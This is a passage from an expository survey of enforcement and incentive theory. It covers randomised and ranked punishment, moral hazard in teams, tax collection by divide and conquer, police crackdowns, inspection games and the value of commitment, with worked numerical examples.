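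| 0.94 | 4.76 | Each restrained with probability 0.69; always shut off after bad quality | 4.48 |
| 0.90 | 4.60 | Both heavy; never shut off | 4.28 |

Park and van der Schaar restrict this comparison to targets that treat the players alike, and the restriction matters in the last two rows. Suppose the principal assigns heavy use to one player and light use to the other, and shuts off the service with probability 0.39 after bad quality. Neither player then gains by deviating. The heavy user gets 4.91 and the light user 4.12, an average of 4.51, more than the best symmetric rule yields in either case. The light user, however, would get more without a principal, 4.28.

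### What the lottery is for

With *s* = 1 in the first case, the rule would still deter heavy use, since a restrained player would get 4.80 and a heavy user 4.76. But each compliant player would lose 0.04 instead of 0.032. As with the farms, randomising reduces a penalty of fixed size to the smallest expected penalty that still deters. Noise strengthens the case for randomising, because the principal now punishes compliant players regularly, not only when a threat fails by accident.

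A principal who could partially reduce the service would not need to punish at random. Cutting the service to a fifth of its normal level after every bad signal would produce the same average payoffs as shutting it off four times in five. In his lecture, Holmström goes further and argues that random pay is wasteful when the principal can adjust the amount. A risk-averse agent values a gamble at less than its average, so the principal can replace the gamble with a smaller sure payment that the agent likes just as well, and keep the difference. Holmström adds that the conclusion can change if the agent's taste for money depends on how hard it works. Randomising is therefore useful in the two-player example for a practical reason, which is that the principal can't finely adjust the penalty. Random inspection is useful for a different reason, because it lets the principal inspect less often.

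### How long to watch before punishing

A principal can also reduce its losses by improving the signal. Under Holmström's informativeness principle, an additional signal, however noisy, is worth using exactly when it adds to what the principal can already infer about the action. Suppose a householder's precautions affect whether burglars get in but not how much they take. The insurer should then charge a fixed deductible for a break-in, to encourage care, and cover the rest of the loss, because the size of the loss adds no evidence about the precautions.

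More evidence usually takes more time to gather, though, and delaying a punishment weakens it. Park and van der Schaar work out this trade-off for five players who share a channel for 100 time slots. A packet gets through only if no one else transmits in the same slot. Each player picks a transmission probability of 0.2 or 0.8 and keeps it throughout. If all pick 0.2, the channel carries a total of 0.41 packets per slot. If only one player picks 0.8, its own rate rises fourfold, from 0.08 to 0.33. If all pick 0.8, the total falls to 0.0064, or about one packet every 156 slots.

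The principal's device can detect only whether a slot is idle or busy. A slot is idle 33 per cent of the time when everyone is restrained and 8 per cent when one player is a heavy user. The device counts the idle slots in a test phase of *t* slots, then chooses a transmission probability for the remaining slots, where its transmissions destroy the players' packets.

The fewer idle slots the device hears, the higher the likelihood ratio in favour of heavy use. The best rule therefore assigns full punishment to the lowest counts, starting from zero and moving up until the total is just enough to deter heavy use. At the last count, it usually assigns only part of the full punishment. With a test phase of 18 slots, a restrained group leaves nearly six slots idle on average, and a group with one heavy user about one and a half. The best rule jams all 82 remaining slots if the device has heard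 two idle slots or fewer, jams each remaining slot with probability 0.97 after exactly three, and does not jam after four or more. The device punishes a group with one heavy user about 95 per cent of the time and a restrained group about 11 per cent of the time. Total throughput is 0.37, against an ideal of 0.41.

The best test phase in this example lasts 18 slots. A single slot gives the device too little information to deter anyone, because the channel is busy 67 per cent of the time even when everyone complies. If the test phase is too long, punishment comes too late. A heavy user earns four times the restrained rate during the test phase, so after 25 slots it has already earned what a restrained player earns in all 100, and even perfect detection could not deter it. Because detection is imperfect, the longest test phase that still deters heavy use is 20 slots.

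This result depends heavily on players keeping their transmission probabilities fixed. A player that could change its probability would transmit with restraint for the first 18 slots, while the device was counting, and heavily for the other 82. As with the extreme rules, every player transmitting heavily also remains an equilibrium.

### When only the joint result is visible

In both models the punishment falls on everybody, because the principal cannot tell who cheated. Holmström's 1982 article studies this problem in teams where effort is private and only the total output, which has no noise, is visible. Border's lecture notes *Moral hazard in teams* (2004) give the proof step by step.

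Suppose two players each choose to work or shirk. Output is 16 if both work, 12 if one does and 8 if neither does, and working costs a player 3. If they split the output equally, each gets 8 − 3 = 5 when both work. A player who shirks alone gets 6, so both shirk and each gets 4.

No other way of dividing the output helps. To deter the first player from shirking, its share must fall by at least 3 when output drops from 16 to 12. The second player's share must also fall by at least 3, because output is the same whichever of them shirked. The shares must fall by at least 6 in total, but output has fallen by only 4. Holmström's theorem generalises this to any number of players who can vary their effort continuously. At the efficient level of effort, a player that slackens slightly saves itself about as much as the team loses. To deter everyone, each player must lose that amount, so *n* players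 must together lose *n* times what the team lost. No rule that always distributes exactly what the team produced can do this.

A rule that sometimes withholds output can get both players to work. Holmström's group penalty pays each player 8 if output reaches 16 and nothing if it falls short. A player that shirks alone then gets 0 instead of 5, so neither gains by shirking if the other works. The penalty would hit an innocent player as hard as a guilty one, but it is never imposed when both work, because together they always produce 16. The principal can therefore reach the ideal without knowing who cheated, provided that compliance never produces the punished result. As with earlier rules, there is also a bad equilibrium in which both shirk, because if one player shirks, the other would lose 3 by working and still get nothing.

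Once compliance can produce a bad result, Park and van der Schaar's theorem applies again. Suppose bad luck reduces output to 12 one year in ten even when both players work. Withholding everything in those years lowers each player's average payoff by 0.6 compared with an equal split. The principal does better with a milder penalty, such as paying each player 4.67 after a shortfall. Working and shirking then both yield 4.67, only 0.13 below the 4.8 that the players would get if they could be trusted to work.

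### The outsider who gains from failure

After a shortfall, 12 units of output remain, and both players would rather share them than throw them away. Their threat to throw them away is not credible unless something stops them from changing the agreement. Holmström suggested promising the forfeited output to an outsider, who would then oppose renegotiation. This makes the threat credible for the same reason that the farms would have believed a principal that profited from its deductions.

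Rasmusen (1987) objects in *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams* that the outsider now benefits if the team falls short. In the example, it could secretly pay one player 6 to shirk, which is more than the 5 that player gets by working. The outsider would collect 12 and keep the other 6, and the player that worked would get nothing.

Rasmusen's alternative needs no outsider. If output falls short, the team picks one member by lot as a scapegoat. The scapegoat forfeits its share and perhaps pays a fine, and the others divide everything. The team always pays out exactly what it produced, so by Holmström's theorem the scheme should fail, and it does fail for players who care only about their average income. In the two-player example, a shirker would get 12 or nothing with equal chances, an average of 6, the same as under an equal split. Fines don't change this average, since what one player pays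 the other receives.

But the theorem assumes that players are indifferent to risk. Suppose a player values money at its square root and working costs 0.5 on that scale. If both players work, it gets √8 − 0.5, or 2.33. If it shirks under an equal split, it gets √6, or 2.45, so it prefers to shirk. If it shirks under the lottery, it gets √12 half the time and nothing otherwise, an average of 1.73, so it prefers to work. Rasmusen proves that a scheme of this kind can achieve efficient effort whenever the players are sufficiently averse to risk or have enough wealth for the fines to be large.

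This is compatible with Holmström's view that random pay is wasteful, because the two lotteries occur in different places. Holmström's agent faces the gamble while working as agreed, so the principal has to compensate it for the risk. Rasmusen's lottery lies off the equilibrium path, so nobody has to play it or be compensated for its risk, and the risk makes it a better deterrent. The riskiest version, which Rasmusen calls the massacre, punishes everyone except one randomly chosen member, who takes everything. With three players and 20 units left after a shortfall, a shirker whose utility is the square root of money would have an expected utility of 2.11 under the scapegoat scheme and 1.49 under the massacre. Rasmusen proves that the massacre can sustain efficient effort if any scheme that pays out the whole output can.

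The lottery is also open to renegotiation between the shortfall and the draw, when all the players would prefer to cancel it and share equally. After the draw, the winners will block any change. Rasmusen therefore suggests making the draw automatic and immediate. If output becomes known only after the work is done, the team can hold the draw in between. Anyone who objects then must have shirked, because a player who expects full output has no reason to fear the result.

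Rasmusen acknowledges that the scheme relies on luck not affecting output. If output sometimes fell short despite everyone's effort, the massacre would ruin innocent players more often than the scapegoat scheme would, and its advantage might disappear. Rasmusen also grants that readers may find punishment by lot morally distressing, but replies that most people consider tournaments fair even though luck helps decide who loses.

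### Players who know more than the principal

A principal that sees every action may still not know what the players want. For this case, Canzian and colleagues propose a scheme of reports, recommendations and threats that also includes a lottery. After the players have acted, a device randomly picks one complete intervention rule, with probabilities that may depend on the reports, and responds as that rule prescribes.

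Such a scheme reaches the ideal exactly when two conditions hold. First, for every combination of needs, the principal can sustain the ideal actions with a threat that it never has to carry out. Second, each player prefers to report honestly, assuming that the others do so, everyone follows the recommendations and no punishment occurs. The principal then recommends the ideal actions and backs them with a suitable threat. The second condition is harder to meet because the threat does not deter a player from lying and then following the recommendation.

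In the flow-control application, players send data through a server with a capacity of 5 megabits per second. A player's payoff is its data rate, raised to a power, times the unused capacity, which determines the delay. The power is equally likely to be 0.1, for players that mind delay most, or 1, for players that want speed. A principal that knew each player's power could reach the ideal with a device able to send about 4.5 megabits per second of its own traffic. With *n* players, the device would have to add at least *n* − 1 units of traffic for each unit by which a player exceeded its target. The lottery over rules is unnecessary because the device sees the actions exactly and can vary its traffic freely.

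When the principal has to ask players how much they need, whether they benefit from answering truthfully depends on how many there are. A player with low need who claims high need gets a higher recommended rate but also a more crowded server. With two players, it averages 3.30 by telling the truth and 2.97 by lying, so it reports truthfully and the principal reaches the ideal. In a larger group, one player's exaggeration slows the server less. Canzian and colleagues report that the ideal is guaranteed for up to three players, but their formulas give a limit of two. With three, the player averages 2.97 by telling the truth and 2.99 by lying.

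For larger groups they propose a procedure that starts with the ideal recommendations and checks whether any type of player would gain by posing as another. If so, it slightly raises the recommendation for the honest player of that type, towards the rate it would choose without a principal, and repeats this until nobody gains by lying. The procedure always ends, because at the rates players would choose without a principal, each is already doing the best it can. But each step adds traffic, and under the resulting scheme the expected delay rises almost in proportion to the number of players.

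This growing delay is why ignoring the reports works better with eight or more players. Recommending a single rate is inefficient because players with different needs get the same service, but it keeps the delay low and roughly constant as the group grows. In computations with four players, the single rate reached the ideal when every player was certain to have a high need and did worst when the two types were equally common. The scheme based on reports was much less sensitive to the mix, since it gives every type a reason to be honest, however rare that type is.

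## When there are more violators than the principal can punish

A principal that jams a shared channel can punish ten heavy users as easily as one, but many principals have to deal with violators one at a time. A tax office freezes one bank account after another, and an inspector can visit only so many farms in a month. Once there are more violators than the principal can punish, each violator's risk of punishment depends on how many others there are.

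Chassang, Del Carpio and Kapon (2022) study this problem in *Using Divide and Conquer to Improve Tax Collection*, where a government collects known debts. Suppose ten players each owe 100 and can settle for 90. The principal sees who refuses but can collect by force from only one player. The law also bars it from taking more than the 100 owed, so it cannot make up for a small risk of forced collection with a huge fine.

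Under random enforcement, the principal picks one refuser by lot. The table compares what a player can expect from refusing with the sure cost of 90 from settling.

| Other players who refuse | Refuser's chance of collection | Average loss from refusing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 50 |
| 4 | 1/5 | 20 |
| 9 | 1/10 | 10 |

A player does better by settling if everyone else settles, but by refusing if even one other player refuses. So all ten settling is an equilibrium, and so is none settling. Kapon, Del Carpio and Chassang (2024), in *Using Divide-and-Conquer to Improve Tax Collection*, note that other economists have called the second outcome a tax riot.

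The equilibrium in which everyone settles is fragile. A player who thinks that each of the other nine will independently refuse with a probability above about 2.4 per cent should refuse as well. Unlike the players on the wireless channel, these players have no shared interest in the equilibrium, since they lose 90 each when everyone settles and only 10 on average when nobody does. At any price from 10 to 100, there is also an equilibrium in which everyone refuses. The principal could remove it by cutting the price below 10, but would then give up more than nine tenths of the debt.

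### Announcing an order

Under ranked enforcement, the principal numbers the players from 1 to 10 before they choose and commits to collecting from the refuser with the lowest number. Player 1 then loses 100 by refusing and 90 by settling, whatever the others do, so player 1 settles. Player 2 could refuse and escape collection only if player 1 also refused. Since player 1 will settle, player 2 settles too.

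Likewise, if players 1 to *k* settle, player *k* + 1 would lose 100 by refusing, so it also settles. By induction all ten settle, and this argument rules out every other outcome.

The same proof works for any number of players. Being able to collect once is enough for the principal to make 10,000 players settle at any price below 100, and it never has to do so. The threat makes player 1 settle, which leaves the same threat available for player 2, and so on. Each player must know its own number and that the others know theirs, but it doesn't need to know who holds which number.

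The proof assumes that the principal will spend its only collection on the first refuser, but a principal without commitment might prefer to save it.

### Players who cannot pay

Some players will not pay because they cannot. They may be short of cash, or the tax office may have billed someone who moved away. The principal cannot tell them from players who could pay, and each player who cannot pay uses up a collection.

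Suppose there are 1,000 players and the principal can collect from 100 of them, a share α of 10 per cent. Each player is unable to pay with probability *q* = 20 per cent. The first 100 in the ranking face certain collection if they refuse, so all who can pay do. About 20 cannot, which leaves 80 collections for the players further down. The next 80 therefore face the same threat, and about 16 of them cannot pay, which leaves 64 collections. The threat reaches 100 + 80 + 64 + … = 100/0.2 = 500 players in total.

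In general, it reaches the top α/*q* of the ranking, or everyone if *q* is smaller than α. Players in the lower half refuse because they know that about 100 people above them cannot pay and will use up the principal's capacity to punish. Chassang and colleagues prove that this cut-off becomes exact as the group grows.

At a price just under 100, the 400 players who settle pay nearly 40,000 in total. Random enforcement can match this in its good equilibrium, where everyone able to settle does so. That leaves 200 refusers for 100 collections, so each refuser has a one-half chance of collection and nobody will settle for more than 50. The principal then gets 50 from each of 800 players. But it has to know *q* to set that price, and there is still an equilibrium in which nobody settles.

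No scheme of reports, offers and threats can raise more than 40,000. A player who can pay can always claim that it cannot, so on average it will pay at most 100 times the chance of collection it would face after that claim. About 200 players make the claim truthfully, and 100 collections give each of them a one-half chance of collection. The principal can therefore get at most 50 on average from each of the 800 who can pay.

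A discount can raise more money if it enables more people to pay. Suppose that at a price of 80 only 8 per cent of players cannot pay. The 100 collections are now more than enough for those players, so the threat reaches everybody and the principal gets 80 from each of the other 920, or 73,600. Each additional payer brings in money and also frees a collection for someone further down the ranking.

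When players differ in what they owe (*D*) and in their probability of being unable to pay (*q*), the best ranking is by the score (1 − *q*)*D*/*q*. This is the payment the principal can expect from a player divided by the number of collections it can expect to use on that player, so it measures the money raised per collection. The table shows this for three groups, each large enough to use all 100 collections.

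| Debt | Chance of being unable to pay | Score | Players reached by 100 collections | Money raised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 50% | 300 | 200 | 30,000 |
| 60 | 20% | 240 | 500 | 24,000 |
| 100 | 50% | 100 | 200 | 10,000 |

A player who owes 60 can rank ahead of one who owes 100, so enforcement may fall hardest on small debtors with a steady income. If some players take more work to collect from than others, the principal also divides each score by the work required. The principal should not base the score on a player's own payment record, because a player could then lower their rank by paying badly. Kapon and colleagues left that record out of the individual ranks when they tried ranked enforcement in Lima.

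### Letting time replace reasoning

Player 1 can decide without predicting what the others will do. Player 10 settles only if it is more than 90 per cent sure that all nine players ahead of it will settle, which means being about 98.8 per cent sure of each. Random enforcement requires less confidence, about 97.6 per cent. The ranking gives player 10 a reason to be that confident, but player 10 has to follow nine steps of reasoning, and Kapon and colleagues note that people in laboratories rarely get beyond two or three. A single mistake can also do a lot of damage, because if player 3 refuses in error, players 4 to 10 can all refuse safely.

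Chassang and colleagues deal with this by letting players settle at any time before a deadline and telling each one its current place in line. Player 2 may wait at first. Once player 1 has settled, player 2 learns that it is now first in line, and it only has to see that 90 is less than 100. Players then only need to avoid an option whose best possible result is worse than another option's worst result, so they no longer need to reason about each other.

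The price also has to rise slowly, for instance from 89 to 91. If it stayed constant, player 1 would lose nothing by waiting until the last moment, and players further back would not get news in time to act on it. If the principal gave no news, only the players it could punish from the start would be sure to settle. In the online experiment by Chassang and colleagues, ranking helped much more with this news than without it.

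Kapon and colleagues turned this into a procedure for a tax office, which they call prioritised iterative enforcement. The office threatens a group at the top of the ranking and sets a deadline. When members pay, it uses the freed capacity to threaten the next taxpayers in the ranking. In theory the groups should be small and the deadlines short, but that assumes people pay as soon as they see that they should.

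Kapon and colleagues use two invented cases to show how delay changes this. In the first, an office has 50 days and can act against 20 people every ten days, and people take ten days to respond to a threat. If it threatens 20 at a time and all of them pay, it gets 100 payers in five rounds. If it threatens 50 at a time, the threat is weaker and only 60 per cent pay, but it gets 150 payers. The 20 who refuse in each round are exactly as many as the office can act against.

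In the second case, 60 per cent of people can find the money within ten days and the rest need 25. The office can carry out 100 collections in all and never threatens more people than it has collections left. With a 25-day deadline, everybody it threatens pays, so it can threaten 100 people twice in 50 days and 200 people pay. With a ten-day deadline, 40 of the first 100 people miss it and the office uses 40 collections on them, so it can threaten only 60 people in the next round. After five rounds, which also take 50 days, about 140 people have paid.

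Clear dates also make the threats easier to believe. In a simple model by Kapon and colleagues, a government keeps its promise to collect if the cost of collecting is no greater than the damage to its reputation from a broken promise, multiplied by the probability that people notice. People are more likely to notice when a government misses a deadline six weeks away than when it fails to act on a vague warning.

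### Paying the first in line to refuse

Ranked enforcement makes everyone's choice depend on the players at the front of the ranking, so the others may try to bribe them to refuse. In the ten-player game, player 1 loses only 10 more by refusing than by settling. The other nine could offer it a little over 10 to refuse, which would exhaust the principal's capacity to punish and save them 810 in total. A higher price reduces the bribe needed, and at a price of 99 a little over 1 would be enough.

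But the players cannot make binding agreements. If the others pay in advance, player 1 can keep the money and settle anyway. If they promise to pay afterwards, they have no reason to once the collection is over. The scheme therefore needs trust, which is more plausible among ten neighbouring firms than among thousands of strangers. With a capacity of 100 collections, the group would also have to bribe 100 players. Chassang and colleagues suggest telling each player only its own place, so that the others do not know whom to approach.

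### Divide and conquer

Economists call such schemes divide and conquer. The principal gives some players a reason to comply whatever the others do, and their compliance gives the rest a reason to comply. *Virtual Implementation in Iteratively Undominated Strategies* (Abreu and Matsushima, 1992) uses similar chains of reasoning to show that a principal can bring about a very wide range of outcomes with probability close to 1. *Coordination and Discrimination in Contracting with Externalities* (Segal, 2003) analyses divide-and-conquer strategies for a principal who offers contracts to several parties, each affected by what the others accept.

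These schemes often treat identical players differently. Winter (2003), in *Incentives and Discrimination*, proved that the cheapest way to get a team to work can be to reward identical workers unequally. A two-worker example from Halac, Lipnowski and Rappoport (2020), in *Rank Uncertainty in Organizations*, shows why. A project succeeds only if both workers complete their tasks. A worker who works always completes the task, and one who shirks completes it, say, half the time. Working costs 1, and the principal can pay bonuses only for success.

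A bonus of 2 is just enough for a worker who expects the other to work, since working yields 2 − 1 = 1 and shirking yields 2/2 = 1. But if the other shirks, working yields 0 and shirking yields 0.5, so it is also an equilibrium for both to shirk. A bonus of 4 makes one worker willing to work even if the other shirks, and the second worker then needs a bonus of only 2. The principal pays a total of 6, plus a small amount to break ties, and one worker gets twice the bonus of the other even though they are identical.

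Secrecy reduces both the cost and the inequality in pay. Suppose the principal privately offers the first worker 4 or 2 with equal chances, and the second worker knows only the odds. The second is at least 50 per cent sure that the first will work, and so will work for 2.67. Because the second will work, the first will also work when offered 2. The average cost falls to 5.67. Halac and colleagues prove that the best scheme leaves identical workers equally unsure of their rank and pays them almost the same, here about 2.67 each. The advantage disappears if workers can show each other their contracts.

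In the tax game, the principal can rank some players first for punishment at no cost, because the threat goes unused when they comply. Chassang and colleagues find that hiding the ranks would not raise more money, since a player unsure of its rank will agree to pay only a proportionately smaller amount. But ranking makes payments very unequal. Of the 800 players who could pay in the larger example, 400 pay nearly 100 and 400 pay nothing, whereas all 800 pay 50 in the good equilibrium of random enforcement.

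### Concentrating checks when violations are hidden

A tax office already knows who has not paid, so it needs capacity only to punish. Police looking for speeding drivers or hidden weapons also use capacity to search, even when the person they check has done nothing wrong. *A Theory of Optimal Random Crackdowns* (Eeckhout, Persico and Todd, 2010) shows that a principal who must search for violators may also gain by treating identical people unequally.

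In their example, 50 of 100 citizens would never commit a crime, and the other 50 would do so unless they were certain to be caught. The police cannot tell the two groups apart and can check only 50 people. If they choose at random, everyone has a one-half chance of being checked, and all 50 potential offenders commit crimes. Half of each group has brown eyes. If the police instead announce that they will check everyone with brown eyes and nobody else, only the 25 blue-eyed potential offenders commit crimes.

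Whether concentrating checks helps depends on how people respond to risk. In the example, a half chance of a check deters nobody and certainty deters everybody, so splitting the checks evenly wastes them. If the first increases in risk deterred the most people, concentrating checks would increase violations. Suppose violations fall from 50 to 20 per cent when the chance of a check rises from zero to a quarter, and only to 10 per cent when it reaches a half. Checking everyone with a chance of a quarter leaves 20 per cent violating, while checking half the people with a chance of a half and ignoring the rest leaves 30 per cent.

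Eeckhout and colleagues prove that the police almost never need more than two groups, one checked heavily and one checked lightly. On a graph of violations against the probability of a check, splitting people between two probabilities gives a point on the straight line joining them. The best split uses the lowest such line, and adding a third probability cannot get below it. When the budget grows a little, the police should enlarge the heavily checked group without changing either probability.

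For a crackdown to work, people must know which group they are in and be unable to switch easily. Unlike ranked enforcement, a crackdown frees no capacity when people comply, because the police still have to check them. If the police could see every crime without having to check, they could deter all 50 potential offenders in the example with one available punishment and an announced order for punishing offenders.

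Eeckhout and colleagues tested the theory on speeding controls in the Belgian province of Eastern Flanders from 2000 to 2003, using records of 6.5 million vehicles. The police announced some controls in the press, on the radio and online, giving the stretch of motorway and a six-hour period but hiding the radar. The number of tickets they could process limited their enforcement. This limit strengthens the case for crackdowns, because heavily watched drivers speed less, so each check produces fewer tickets.

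Drivers faced a chance of about 20 to 25 per cent of passing a radar during an announced control and about 1 or 2 per cent otherwise, which fits the prediction of two groups. In 2002 the police could issue more than twice as many tickets as in 2000. The share of road sections and periods with announced controls rose from 1.2 to 6.2 per cent, while the intensity of each control stayed roughly the same, as the theory predicts. But police who kept to a standard length of control would have produced the same pattern. The data also contain only two levels of risk, too few to tell whether drivers respond to risk in the way that makes concentrating enforcement worthwhile.

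Announcements reduced the share of speeding vehicles modestly, by amounts that depend on the statistical model. On one motorway, the share fell from about 3 per cent to between 2.6 and 2.9 per cent, a relative reduction of 5 to 16 per cent. The relative reductions on two other motorways were 8 to 19 per cent and 2 to 9 per cent. Eeckhout and colleagues estimate that 10,000 more tickets would deter about 4,000 drivers. The expense would be justified if preventing a death is worth about $6.8 million, which is within the range economists commonly use.

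Criminologists have offered a different explanation of crackdowns, as a bluff that makes people overestimate the risk at other times or places. The Belgian data do not support this explanation, because speeding did not fall on other roads on days with an announced control. Drivers may still take time to learn the odds of being caught. Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues (2024), in *The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources*, model offenders who learn gradually about enforcement, and argue that police may gain by intervening intensively in the most productive location while offenders are still learning.

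The Belgian police moved their announced controls from road to road. In the model, watching the same road every day would deter just as many drivers, and Eeckhout and colleagues suspect that the police rotated the controls to share the burden fairly. A principal using ranked enforcement could also share the burden by drawing a new order each season, since the unravelling requires only that players know their places before they choose.

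## What commitment is worth and where it comes from

Ranked enforcement, like the other rules, works only if players trust the principal to do what it announced. The inspection game, a standard model, shows how much that trust can be worth.

### The inspection game

A player chooses whether to comply or violate, and at the same time the principal chooses whether to inspect. A violator gains 20 if the principal does not inspect and loses 80 if it does. The principal loses 10 by inspecting. It loses 50 from an undetected violation but only 30 from a detected one, including the 10 for inspecting, because it can undo part of the damage.

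| Payoffs (principal, player) | Player complies | Player violates |
|---|---|---|
| Principal inspects | −10, 0 | −30, −80 |
| Principal does not inspect | 0, 0 | −50, 20 |

If the principal were sure to inspect, the player would comply, and then the principal would have no reason to inspect. In the only Nash equilibrium both randomise, each at the rate that leaves the other indifferent. The player is indifferent when 20(1 − *p*) = 80*p*, so the principal inspects one time in five. The principal is indifferent when the probability of a violation, *q*, satisfies 10 + 20*q* = 50*q*, so the player violates one time in three. The principal loses 16.7 on average.

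Suppose the principal can commit to an inspection rate and the player knows the rate before choosing. At 21 per cent, a violator loses 1 on average, so the player complies and the principal loses only 2.1, the cost of the inspections. Commitment is therefore worth about 14.6 to the principal, even though the inspection rate is almost the same as before. The player is no worse off, since it averaged 0 in the earlier equilibrium too. The commitment has to be binding, because once the player complies, the principal would rather cancel the inspections.

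The mathematician Michael Maschler published this observation in 1966, as *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) recounts. In his model, the principal has a limited number of inspections to spread over several periods, and its commitment secures compliance only while some remain. Suppose the principal has one free inspection for two seasons and uses it in the first with probability *p*. The player sees whether it has been used, and getting caught ends the game. If the principal inspects in the first season, the player can safely violate in the second and gain 20. If not, the player has to comply in the second. Complying at first is therefore worth 20*p*, and violating at first is worth 20(1 − *p*) − 80*p*. These are equal at *p* = 1/6, so the player complies in the first season if *p* is just above that. About one time in six, the principal uses its inspection in the first season and the player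 violates in the second.

Later writers call this arrangement inspector leadership. The survey *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) argues that it suits inspection particularly well because a principal can announce its strategy, while a player who intends to break the law cannot.

### What a heavier fine does

Suppose a new law raises the fine, so that an inspected violator loses 180 instead of 80. Without commitment, the principal now inspects half as often, because an inspection rate of one in ten is enough to make the player indifferent between violating and complying. The player still violates one time in three, because that rate depends only on the principal's payoffs, and the principal still loses 16.7. With commitment, the principal could halve its announced inspection rate, which would cut its loss from about 2 to about 1.

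The political scientist George Tsebelis concluded from this that penalties in general have no impact on crime (Tsebelis 1990, *Penalty has no Impact on Crime*). In two further models in Tsebelis (1993), *Penalty and Crime*, penalties again changed what the police do but not the level of crime. This contradicted Gary Becker's 1968 economic analysis, in which he recommended very high penalties combined with a very low probability of capture.

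Franckx (2002), in *Penalty and crime with lumpy choices*, reviews the dispute that followed. Hirshleifer and Rasmusen replied that the police can announce a policy and stick to it, in which case penalties do matter. They also objected that people choose how much crime to commit, not just whether to commit any. Franckx kept the assumption that the agency cannot commit, but gave players several levels of compliance to choose from. Small changes in the fines then don't affect the players' behaviour, but large ones can shift the game to a different equilibrium. This kind of shift also occurs in the two-choice game. If the fine is so low that even an inspected violator gains 5, the player always violates and the principal always inspects. Raising the fine until inspected violators lose money cuts violations from every time to one time in three, and raising it further does not reduce them any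 more.

Without commitment, the violation rate equals the cost of an inspection divided by the damage that detection undoes, here 10/30. Reducing the inspection cost to 3 would lower the rate to one in ten, and rewarding the principal for each detection would also lower it. These changes may not reduce violations if the inspector moves first, since Andreozzi (2004), in *Rewarding policemen increases crime*, found that stronger incentives for inspectors increase violations in a variant where the inspector commits.

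The result that fines don't matter also assumes that everyone is at the equilibrium. Ishikawa and Fontanari (2025), in *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game*, simulated finite populations of citizens and inspectors who copy more successful peers. Chance eventually drives such a population to a state in which either everyone commits the crime or no one does. Crime was more likely to disappear with heavy fines, or with fines only slightly above the gain from crime, than with moderate fines. When inspectors were very scarce, the size of the fine didn't matter.

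### When the principal does better to wait

Commitment can also be a mistake. *Commitment versus Flexibility in Enforcement Games* (Leshem and Tabbach, 2012) considers offences whose harm the principal can see and partly repair, such as an oil spill. The principal can commit beforehand to investigating every spill equally hard, or wait and investigate large spills harder. Waiting gives a polluter who expects this response a reason to keep the spill small, and the principal avoids overspending on minor cases.

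Waiting is better when the sanction is low, because polluters then respond little to an announced level of enforcement. Committing is better when the cost of extra enforcement rises slowly, because a principal that waits would then ease off sharply after a slightly smaller spill, and polluters would take advantage of that. This comparison assumes that the commitment treats all spills alike. A principal that could commit to a separate response for each size of spill would never do worse by committing, because it could announce exactly what it would have done by waiting.

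### Rules built into a device

The most literal form of commitment is a machine that follows the rule, such as the interfering transmitter in the wireless networks of Xiao and colleagues. With such a machine, nobody decides case by case whether a user deserves punishment.

The device commits the owner only to the extent that the owner cannot reprogram it or switch it off. When users stick to the target, the device stays silent, so they cannot tell whether it is working or unplugged. The owner might run a demonstration now and then, but this would cause them some interference. A machine also applies the rule when the result is wrong, for instance when its sensor is faulty, and an override to correct such cases would also let the owner spare real offenders.

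### Delegation to someone who will enforce

A principal unwilling to punish can appoint someone who will. Schelling's examples included extortionists who employ sadists as collectors and governments that publicly give authority to a commander whose temperament is known.

The agent's contract can provide commitment, as temperament can. Melumad and Mookherjee (1989), in *Delegation as Commitment*, consider a government that can commit only to the overall features of its tax audits, because outsiders cannot verify how it divides the audit budget among taxpayers. If it controls those details itself, it usually does worse than it would with full commitment. It can do as well as with full commitment by delegating the details to a manager whose pay depends only on the overall figures.

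How well an agent enforces compliance depends on what the principal pays for. Suppose the principal in the inspection game hires an agent who bears the cost of 10 per inspection and earns 100 for each violator caught. The agent inspects only if at least one player in ten is violating, so violations settle at 10 per cent. A bonus of 1,000 would lower them to 1 per cent, but no bonus per violator can eliminate them, because an agent who never catches anybody earns nothing. A contract that requires 21 inspections per 100 players, regardless of the results, would bring full compliance, but an agent paid for visits has little reason to look carefully.

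*Decentralized Deterrence, with an Application to Labor Tax Auditing* (Di Porto, Persico and Sahuguet, 2012) estimates how much this problem matters in practice. In theory, a tax authority raises the most revenue by auditing only firms that report less than some threshold, often enough that none of them cheats. Auditors following that plan would never find a cheat, so if their pay depends on the evasion they uncover, they will drift towards firms above the threshold, where the cheats are.

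Records from INPS, the Italian agency that collects labour taxes, were consistent with its auditors trying to catch as many cheats as possible. Di Porto and colleagues calculated that a committed threshold policy would have raised revenue by only about 5 per cent, partly because INPS was already collecting more than 80 per cent of the theoretical maximum. The estimated gain comes from a model fitted to audits that the agency itself selected, so it depends on the model being right about unaudited firms. It is still a useful caution against generalising from the inspection game, where commitment removes nearly nine tenths of the principal's loss.

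Delegation also fails if the principal can secretly overrule the agent, or if violators can bribe the agent for less than its bonus. Players who suspect either will discount the threat.

### Laws and budgets

Legislatures can bind an agency, but they often fix the fine when it would matter more to fix the inspection rate. In Franckx's model, the legislature sets the fines and the agency then decides how often to inspect. This is the inspection game without commitment, in which the only effect of a moderate increase in the fine is fewer inspections. A statute could instead set a minimum inspection rate, but the agency would need money to meet it every year, and the legislature could later amend the statute.

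Paying for inspections in advance is a partial substitute for a promise to carry them out. Leshem and Tabbach point out that an enforcer can commit itself through contracts with its employees. Suppose salaries paid in advance cover 9 of the 10 that each inspection costs, and the principal hires enough staff to inspect slightly more than one player in five. An additional inspection now costs only 1, so the violation rate falls from one in three to one in thirty. The principal pays 1.8 in salaries and loses another 1.7 in the game, for a total of 3.5. This secures most of the benefit of commitment without a promise about what the staff will do. The effect lasts as long as the contracts, and an agency that can reassign its inspectors to other work has not sunk the cost.

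### Reputation

Selten showed in 1978 that a principal facing many players may be unable to deter later ones by punishing the first few. Suppose the principal faces 100 players, one per season, and each has seen everything that happened before. Punishing lowers the principal's own payoff, so it will not punish player 100, because no later player remains to deter. Player 100 therefore violates the rule, whatever happened earlier. Since punishing player 99 cannot change that, the principal will not punish player 99 either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier player. Selten told this as a story about a chain store fighting off local competitors, and he did not believe that real competitors would keep challenging the store after watching several fights.

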